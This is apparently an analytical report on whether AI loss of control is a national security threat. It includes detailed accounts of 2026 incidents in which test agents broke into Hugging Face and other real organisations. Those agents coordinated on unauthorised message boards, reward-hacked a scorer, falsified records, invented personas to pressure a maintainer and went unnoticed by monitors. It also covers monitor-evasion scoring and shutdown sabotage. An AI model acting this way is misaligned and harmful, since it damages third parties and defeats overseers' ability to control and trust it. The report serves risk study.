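*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes a process with a trigger, in which small disruptions gradually weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. An AI malfunction could be that event, but a cyberattack, a solar storm or a war that destroyed data centres could do the same damage, as could a decision to switch the system off. If the health service shut down its system after six years because of a suspected fault, seven deliveries in eight would have no one to plan them, and patients could die as a result.

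*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system is hostile. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI could do the work and fight the wars, that need would shrink. Elections and laws would still exist, but citizens would have less power to make anyone respect them. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future.

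Poverty is the most direct route from disempowerment to mass death. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a scenario in which AI takes over paid work and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. For this to kill millions, governments would also have to keep refusing to share the wealth that AI produced, even as people starved. Oil states are a rough comparison. Some need little from their citizens and rarely listen to them, but most still provide food and medicine, if only to prevent unrest. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI would also make unrest easier to suppress.

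*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption. The assumption is questionable because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and international trade, which a society in serious decline might not be able to keep running. AI and robots could perhaps maintain all of this themselves one day, but the scenario would then require much more capable AI than its gradual start suggests.

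On present evidence, dependence on automation is more likely to kill large numbers of people by making an otherwise manageable failure unmanageable than by gradually taking control away from them. The gradual route has no precedent and would give people years to change course, although they would have less power to do so each year. Automated systems have already failed suddenly many times, but so far enough people have usually still known how to do the work by hand.

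## Whether AI systems already act outside human authority

The case for a third class of threat requires AI systems that act against real targets without human authorisation, whereas dependence on automation can arise even when systems follow instructions. AI systems acted this way several times in 2026, mostly while developers or officials were testing how well AI agents could hack. A security analyst would ask whether these agents could do serious harm and whether they intended to, as with any suspected adversary.

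### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident began with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into software through one specified weakness and bring back hidden data, known as a flag, as proof. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep off the internet and apart from each other. It had also turned off the filters that normally block hacking, so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

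METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a group of AI agents began exchanging messages and organising their work. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Many of them faced tasks with no solution. On 8 July one of these agents left a note asking for help where other agents could read it, and within hours more than 50 were exchanging messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and the group developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's actions.

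About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in search of information about the test. OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents then attacked OpenAI itself and by 19 July had full control of a cluster of its research computers. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

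The attack ended in stages. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the breach three days later. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July. The software developer Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

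Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several chances to act sooner. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and accessing the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to discover similar behaviour, but those on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

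### A government laboratory, a second developer and a health portal

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts.

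In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

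AISI had turned off the developers' hacking filters and deliberately given its agents internet access, so the agents did not break out of anything. The legal news service Out-Law reports that nobody had told them what they were not allowed to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

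After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a model broke into a real organisation. The instructions had said that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

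The six runs involved three models and three organisations:

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Suspected that this was the real internet, then talked itself out of it |
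| Unreleased research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Automatic security checks removed the software from the site where Mythos 5 had published it. The first of the three break-ins took place in April, and Anthropic found all three in late July. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

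Another OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Alpert's warning about hostile acts with no political decision behind them applies most directly to this case, because a government that blamed a rival state could have retaliated against the wrong party.

Out-Law notes that some commentators suspected the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the developers' products are. That is hard to believe in the Hugging Face case, because the victim disclosed the breach before OpenAI did. A government laboratory with no product to sell also found similar behaviour, and the software platform GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules. Companies may still use the incidents to exaggerate their models' abilities, but the break-ins are well documented.

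### What the agents could do

The agents were clearly capable of serious computer crime. At Hugging Face, they found and used previously unknown flaws. METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, even with much more time, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

Their coordination was far from perfect. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and passed on false rumours about when their computers would restart. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, heard nothing and went ahead. The break-ins that Anthropic found were simpler, using only basic techniques.

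None of the agents in the three sets of tests is known to have escaped permanently or killed anyone, and each agent stopped operating when its run ended. Anthropic's models did not copy themselves out of the company's systems or deliberately try to leave the test environment, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of theirs.

An agent's project could continue after the agent itself had stopped. When OpenAI rebuilt the crashed server in early July, it wiped the agents' first message board, but they had a new one within days. The agent that founded the second board later found another agent with the same task and more time left, and sent it a file of notes. Hundreds of agents worked on plans that this successor drew up. More agents found the board after 13 July and adopted some of its methods. Stopping the agents may therefore not be enough if their notes, accounts and stolen credentials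 remain where new agents can find them.

### The safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all stress that they had disabled protections that customers' versions have, so the incidents are poor evidence of what an ordinary user's AI system will do. OpenAI later measured how often its model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. It also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

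A hundredfold reduction would help, but it may not be enough for tests on this scale. If one agent in ten would attack under test conditions, 20,000 agents would include 2,000 attackers, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave 20. At Hugging Face, a few successful agents were enough to draw in hundreds. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack.

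The missing protections were also mostly external, such as filters and monitors that block or report dangerous requests. Anthropic's models still had their safety training, which is supposed to make a model behave well without supervision. METR understands that OpenAI's research model was not a special version built to obey every request either. The tests showed how much these models' good behaviour depended on the external protections.

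Developers will keep running tests like these, because they cannot find out how dangerous a model is while its abilities are blocked. They can add monitoring and tighter isolation, as all three organisations now promise to do. But OpenAI expects other models to be just as capable soon, including ones that anyone can download, and whoever runs a downloaded model decides which protections to keep.

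### What the agents were after

According to early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026) in July, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Fortune quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In August, METR reached the slightly different conclusion that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked.

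METR had AI tools classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were classified as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, but the main one was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI, however, describes looking up solutions as a primary motive. The disagreement is small, since METR says the two motives were often hard to separate, and both were aimed at getting a passing mark.

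The agents cared about the scorer because they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the permitted way. OpenAI's version made no such check. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted the flags and passed, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

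Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. It has long been a problem in AI, usually on a small scale. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden files and systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced its research model, and that the training had rewarded it. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common.

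Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. They wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. A few refused to take part. Others objected only to certain actions. One agent stopped another from emailing a real researcher under a pretext, and another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Most carried on, with one reasoning, "Task impossible, peers doing it." In a search of about 1,300 records of agents' work, METR's tools found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

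Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small trials of this, aimed at the automated scorer. Agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, though they did disguise malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. The AISI agent with the invented identities went further by trying to deceive a particular person.

METR's findings on motive rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used the model to search and summarise them. They noticed it adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is what a security agency would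 most want to know.

One of the three, giving a personal view in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. That opinion about how serious a warning the attack was does not follow from the evidence about motive, which suggests that the agents were trying to pass a test and gave too little weight to the damage they caused.

### Whether a threat needs intent

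People who define a threat strictly can argue that none of this involved intent. An adversary's goals persist from one situation to the next. A hostile state that fails to steal a weapon design this year, for example, will try again next year by another route. Anthropic says it saw no evidence in its six runs of "a model pursuing a goal of its own", and classes the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it is supported by the fact that the models were instructed to break into a target and told that everything they could reach was simulated.

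The argument fits OpenAI's agents less well. They wrote that the attack was unauthorised, and no one had told them that Hugging Face was part of a simulation. A burglar may want only money and have no malice towards the householder, but he still intends the burglary. In that ordinary sense, an agent comes close to intending an action if it writes that the action is unauthorised and then chooses it.

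Newport would object that the agent has merely produced plausible text. But METR found that the agents wrote openly about cheating in their private reasoning even while they tried to falsify other records, which suggests that they did not write the reasoning for show. The reasoning also helped to predict what they did. In its reasoning, the leading coordinator on the message board expressed hope that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to break into. When other agents found no sign of a connection, it appeared to lose interest in the attack.

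The behaviour also occurred in more than one situation. Models from two developers, in tests at three organisations, went after real targets when their assigned task was hard or seemed impossible. The agents repeatedly used forbidden means to pursue objectives set by whoever had assigned the task. This habit does not amount to the lasting aims of a state or a terrorist group, but defenders can anticipate it because agents with the same training are likely to repeat it.

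Others would ignore intent and count as loss of control any harmful behaviour by an AI system that humans cannot stop in time. Officials would then not have to determine what goes on inside a machine. This definition also draws attention to how quickly humans can intervene, where the record of 2026 is poor.

| Organisation running the tests | Unauthorised attacks began | Organisation noticed its agents' role | Delay |
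|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic | April | Late July | About 3 months |

Once people noticed what the agents were doing, they could stop them. AISI did so within an hour, Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OpenAI began shutting down its runs on the day of its alarm. They had lost control mainly in that they did not know the agents needed stopping. These incidents would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining it. The Hugging Face attack would plainly meet the broader definition in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which requires only that a system exceeded its scope or broke its operators' rules.

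A test that counts whatever people cannot stop in time is too broad. It would include CrowdStrike's faulty update, which did its damage before anybody could stop it, though nobody would call the update an adversary. The test also depends on the defenders as much as on the AI system. If OpenAI is right about its new monitor, the same agents would have counted as a threat in July without the monitor but not with it. Security analysts would call a missing monitor a vulnerability rather than a threat.

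The two approaches are useful for different tasks. Defenders can cut off an intruder without knowing its motive, but they need to know the motive to guess what it will do next. An agent looking for help with a test may leave when it finds none, while a saboteur would stay to do damage.

### Motive, capability and evasion in one score

One laboratory study tries to measure intent and capability together. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, divide the risk into misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They infer motive from behaviour, for example whether a model protects itself from shutdown or seeks more power than its task requires. They then multiply the three:

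Loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

As in the formula for risk, the factors are multiplied, so a low value for any one of them keeps the result low. A model that scores 0.8 for motive and 0.8 for capability but only 0.1 for evasion has a product of 0.064. A model that scores 0.5 on all three has a product of 0.125, nearly twice as high, although it is less capable and less misaligned.

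To test whether the score predicts failures, Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases in a closed environment. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and the monitor missed it. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Squaring that figure shows that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models. For particular models in particular scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, which corresponds to about 32% of the variation. The score is therefore much better at ranking models than at predicting what a particular model will do in a given situation.

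Capability alone did not explain the results. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to evasion. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, those that reasoned at length before answering were more capable and also had more misaligned motives.

The study has weaknesses. Huang and colleagues built each scenario from the same traits that make up the score, so some correlation was to be expected. The monitor, GPT-4.1, is an old model and probably easier to fool than a current one. The models they tested were also older than those behind the incidents of 2026. Nobody knows how well simulated failures predict real ones.

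The Hugging Face attack also shows how much the third factor, evasion, depends on the people doing the monitoring, although Huang and colleagues treat it mainly as a model capability. OpenAI's agents made little effort to hide from humans, but they went unnoticed for nine days because the company had not connected its reasoning monitors to the test and had not followed up the earlier alarms.

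## How many people could be killed, and how likely that is

The AI agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 killed nobody, as far as investigators know. People who call loss of control a mass-casualty danger therefore have to base their estimates of the death toll on scenarios and of the likelihood on expert judgement. "Mass-casualty" has no agreed minimum. Some recent AI laws use a threshold of about 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the debate is mostly about millions of deaths.

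### Twelve scenarios with a price

The most systematic list of outcomes is the set of 12 loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues found concrete enough to price.

| Outcome | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Average of the world's wealth and an older estimate of the cost of extinction |
| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 2 to 2.8 billion deaths at $50,000 each |
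| Worldwide economic collapse | $16.7 trillion | Fall in output during the Great Depression |
| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | Estimates of what COVID-19 cost |
| AI locks people out of American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country |
| Conflict between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | Trade lost in a conflict over Taiwan |
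| Long blackouts in the United States and Europe | $2.26 trillion | Value of three months' undelivered electricity |
| Email assistant that makes people anxious | $6.3 billion a year | American medical costs |
| Theft from financial systems | $3 billion | Sum suggested by the scenario |

Stix and colleagues give the range as $30 billion to $550 trillion, although the last two estimates are well below $30 billion. They do not estimate how likely any outcome is, and they suspect that extinction is over-represented because it is unusually easy to price.

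Six of the twelve scenarios, the extinctions and the pandemics, would clearly kill millions of people. The theft and the email assistant would probably kill few or none. The other four might kill a great many, but their damage is estimated in dollars, which doesn't show how many. The upper estimate for the infrastructure scenario scales the damage Hurricane Maria did to Puerto Rico in 2017 up to the size of the American economy. Maria's official death toll was 2,975, in a population of about 3.3 million. The same death rate across the US population would mean roughly 300,000 deaths.

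Stix and colleagues also used a very low value for a life, $50,000, which they took from the legal scholar Richard Posner. They applied it only to extinction and the larger pandemic. If they had applied it everywhere, an event that killed 27,000 people and damaged nothing else would cost $1.35 billion. That is below their $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control, so the event would count only as a deviation. The US Department of Transportation values a life at more than $13 million, and at that value a little over 100 deaths would cross the threshold.

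Using one figure for both severity and persistence also causes problems because several estimates leave out how long the harm lasts. The economic scenario describes "decades" of dislocation, but its estimate, which Stix and colleagues acknowledge is extremely conservative, covers a single 15% fall in output. If output stayed that low for 20 years, the loss would be 20 × $16.7 trillion = $334 trillion, more than half the estimated cost of extinction. In the email scenario, people take years to notice the problem, yet the estimate covers one year. A slow harm can therefore score low on persistence because the estimate covers too short a period.

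### Whether AI could kill everyone

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined the worst outcome, human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the report's lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, explains the method. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

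They considered three routes to human extinction. The first was nuclear war. They think some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out.

Engineered pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. To cause extinction, an AI system would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could not rule out extinction from engineered pathogens, but could not determine whether it was likely.

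The third route was to deliberately heat the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The team called this a true extinction threat but were unsure what AI would add.

On any of these routes, an AI system would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as factories or weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
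- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it are dead

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system without all four would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer still considers it "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone, since somebody might build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He supports safety research but opposes halting AI, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

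Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that the study overstates how hard it would be to kill everyone. It argues that an AI system that had taken control of society would not need to act quickly or secretly, and that history shows whoever controls a population can kill it with simple methods. This is a good reply to the argument about scattered survivors, who would have nobody to protect them. But it assumes that the system has already taken control and can hold it, which is the most doubtful part of the scenario. The system would also have to keep its power stations and computers running.

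Extinction is too high a threshold for a national security threat. A war that killed 99% of humanity would not meet RAND's standard, because some 80 million people would survive. An AI system could kill a million people without meeting all four of RAND's conditions. It would not need the goal of killing people or the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and if it already ran a power grid or a food supply, it might not need to deceive anyone. The study is good evidence that extinction would be difficult, but it has little bearing on whether loss of control could kill millions.

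### Why there is no base rate

Loss of control over AI has never caused mass deaths, so nobody has a base rate for estimating how likely that is. Insurers can price car insurance because millions of people drive and some crash every day. The share who crash in a year is the base rate, which an insurer can adjust for a young driver or an icy region.

Forecasters can look for comparable events instead, such as earlier technological breakthroughs or past catastrophes. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such cases provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. It adds that AI researchers also have no theory from which to deduce the answer. Engineers, by contrast, can use physics to estimate how likely a new bridge is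 to collapse before anyone drives over it.

The absence of deaths so far is only weakly reassuring. Statisticians have a rule that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. Nobody is known to have died in the 141,006 runs covered by Anthropic's review of its hacking tests.

3 ÷ 141,006 = about 1 in 47,000

The true chance of a deadly run could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 21 in a million. Companies run AI agents far more than a million times a year, so there could be no deadly runs or many each year. This range applies only to the models and conditions that Anthropic tested, and newer models will be more capable.

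*Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies a deeper problem, which is that nobody can list everything advanced AI might do, whereas an insurer knows what can happen to a car. Probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list of outcomes is incomplete. The paper recommends that analysts systematically invent plausible catastrophes and then assign losses and probabilities to them. The probabilities would still be judgements, even with a longer list.

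### What experts guess

People in the field often call their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several of these estimates and notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. It quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

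Some surveys define the outcome more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel of experts questioned in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, published in September, reports a survey of national security professionals about a catastrophe that killed at least 10 million people.

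| Who | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Extinction | Not stated | Below 0.01% |
| Forecasters, as Vermeer summarises them | Extinction | 2100 | Often 0–10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, if AI advances rapidly by 2030 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom" | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Catastrophic outcome | Not stated | 10–25% |
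| Elon Musk | "Doom" | Not stated | About 20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Extinction | Not stated | Above 99.99% |
| National security professionals | At least 10 million deaths | 2050 | 40% of them said at least 5% |

Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* gives figures for LeCun and Yampolskiy that differ by a factor of about 10,000. Most of the other estimates are closer together, but they differ in what they estimate. A 10% chance of extinction is much worse than a 10% chance of 10 million deaths. The panel's 10% also applies only if AI advances rapidly, and its members put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%.

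None of these estimates separates loss of control from other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as helping terrorists or states to kill people. An expert who most fears such misuse may give the same number as one who most fears an escaped system. This is the most serious gap in the data for anyone deciding whether loss of control needs its own category.

The security survey shows concern among people who plan for war, and 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. But only a minority, 40%, put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) also reports that the survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

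Present systems probably cannot cause the worst outcomes. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The report came out before that summer's break-ins, in which agents coordinated better than many people expected, but none of the agents survived once people stopped their runs. Most of the risk in these estimates therefore comes from systems that do not exist yet.

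### Two numbers instead of one

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A pilot or a drug regulator would read 10% as a measured risk, and an intolerable one.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to keep the two apart. He would ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and separately how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers need not add up to 100%, because some of the weight can stay with "we don't know". The method comes from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory, and gives two numbers:

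Belief = weight of the evidence for the catastrophe

Plausibility = 1 − weight of the evidence against it

Suppose two analysts both say "10%". The first has studied a familiar kind of accident and assigns 0.08 to the evidence for it and 0.88 to the evidence against, so her belief is 8% and her plausibility is 12%. The second is thinking about a future AI system and assigns 0.01 for and 0.40 against, so his belief is 1% and his plausibility is 60%. A minister who heard only "10%" from each would not know that the second analyst is much less certain.

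CSET, which published Lohn's paper, says the change would be easy because officials would only have to ask two more questions. The answers would also show where research would help, since the second analyst needs evidence much more than the first does. But the weights are still judgements, and experts who disagree about p(doom) will probably disagree about them too.

A wide range is also hard to prove wrong. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that a probability is useful even for a unique event, partly because forecasters stake their reputations on it. If a forecaster says 10% for many different events, observers can check whether about a tenth of them happen. They can learn much less from a forecaster who says "between 1% and 60%". This advantage is limited for loss of control, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction afterwards. It is greater for earlier events, such as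 whether an AI agent will copy itself out of a company's control by a certain date.

### The 5 percent argument

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. They wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that later published the survey. They do not claim the chance is 5%, and they give no time period, death toll or source for the figure.

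Their claim is easier to test with numbers filled in. Suppose the worst case is a million deaths and the period is ten years.

Probability × deaths ÷ years = expected deaths a year

0.05 × 1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 5,000

If the chance is 0.01% instead, the same sum gives 10 deaths a year.

Most recent counts of deaths from terrorism worldwide fall between about 5,000 and 10,000 a year. If the probability of loss of control were 5%, it would belong in roughly the same class as terrorism, but at 0.01% it would rank far below, alongside dangers that governments leave to local officials. Both percentages are within the range of expert opinion, and the available evidence is not enough to choose between them.

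The death toll matters as much as the probability. The next table shows how likely an event would have to be over ten years for its expected deaths to equal 5,000 a year.

| Deaths in the worst case | Ten-year probability that equals 5,000 deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.5% |
| 100 million | 0.05% |
| 8 billion (extinction) | 0.0006%, or about 6 in a million |

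Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' claim is too vague to accept or reject as it stands, because they describe the possible effects of loss of control as anything from isolated incidents to far-reaching harm to national security. If the worst case is extinction, they are right, and a 5% chance is far higher than necessary. A chance of six in a million would be enough, which is close to the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton named for the risk of the first atomic bomb test. But if the worst case is 100,000 deaths, a 5% chance comes to an average of 500 deaths a year, a tenth of the lower count for terrorism.

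The comparison also understates the threat from terrorism, because it sets deaths that terrorists have caused against deaths that AI might cause. Governments spend heavily on counterterrorism partly to prevent a nuclear or biological attack that kills huge numbers of people. Terrorists have never carried one out, so the annual death count omits that risk. A fair ranking would have to include the probability of such an attack, which also has no base rate.

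### When expected deaths are the wrong measure

In the example, there is a 95% chance that nobody dies in the decade and a 5% chance that a million people do. The average is 5,000 deaths a year, but in neither case would 5,000 people die each year. Hospitals can prepare for 5,000 extra deaths every year, but a million at once would overwhelm them, and people with ordinary illnesses would die as well. Emergency planners therefore need to know the size and speed of the event more than they need the average.

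Counting deaths alone makes human extinction, with 8 billion deaths, 8,000 times worse than a disaster that kills a million people. Many people would say it is even worse, because it also prevents all future generations and leaves nobody to recover or learn from the mistake. Others give little weight to people who will never exist.

Multiplying a huge death toll by a tiny probability can make almost any scenario look urgent, and the result depends on a probability too small for anyone to estimate well. Suppose an analyst calculates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the true chance is 1%. The possibility of a mistake adds 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, which is ten times the calculated risk. A better calculation would barely change the total unless it also made serious mistakes less likely.

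Counting deaths leaves out nonlethal harm. Terrorists kill to frighten people and force governments to change policy, which is one reason states respond more strongly to terrorism than to accidents with the same death toll. In a passive loss of control, people could lose the power to govern themselves while living longer than before, and an estimate of expected deaths would not include that loss.

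Officials can ask how much risk they are willing to accept. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 61% of respondents who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and a level they considered acceptable put the risk at or above that level. Asking for both figures separates what people believe about AI from how cautious they are, since two officials who both estimate the risk at 2% may disagree about whether that is too high. It does not make the estimates more reliable.

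For most decisions, officials also need to know how much a measure would reduce the risk and what it would cost. Suppose a loss of control over AI would kill a million people, and a system for reporting AI incidents would cut the risk of that by a tenth. The system would save an expected 500 lives a year if the ten-year chance is 5%, and one life a year if the chance is 0.01%. At $13 million a life, it would be worth $6.5 billion a year in the first case and $13 million in the second. A modest reporting system could be worth having on either estimate. A long pause in AI development would cost far more and could delay medical advances that might have saved lives, so the case for it depends much more on which estimate is right.

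## Warning and emergency response without a human adversary

Governments can watch for a danger and plan for it without knowing how likely it is. Western intelligence services did both throughout the Cold War, although nobody could give a reliable probability of a Soviet attack. But they knew where to look, because preparations for war show up in barracks, ports and radio traffic. Signs that people are losing control of an AI system are more likely to be in a private company's logs, where satellites can't detect them and the company's own staff may overlook them.

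Emergency services would also have to respond differently. After a terrorist attack, police search for the people responsible. If an AI agent were causing the damage, the quickest way to stop it might be to call the company running it, but responders would need to know which company that was.

### How indications and warning works

Intelligence services developed a method called indications and warning after the Second World War. Analysts list what an adversary would probably do before attacking, then watch for those actions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted the method to AI in February 2026. They distinguish an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening.

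The best indicators have few innocent explanations. In January 2022, American officials reported that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. Troops on exercise need food and fuel, but they need large stocks of blood only if their commanders expect casualties.

The US military defines both terms by what they reveal about an adversary's intentions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead propose seven indicators based on the behaviour of AI systems, and they count both laboratory experiments and incidents in real use as evidence.

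| Indicator | What the AI system does | Example or sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues other aims while appearing to behave | Models misbehaved less when they recognised a test |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get around controls | Models learned to target the 2% of users who were easiest to manipulate |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs in people | GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight so that a worker would solve a test designed to block bots |
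| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
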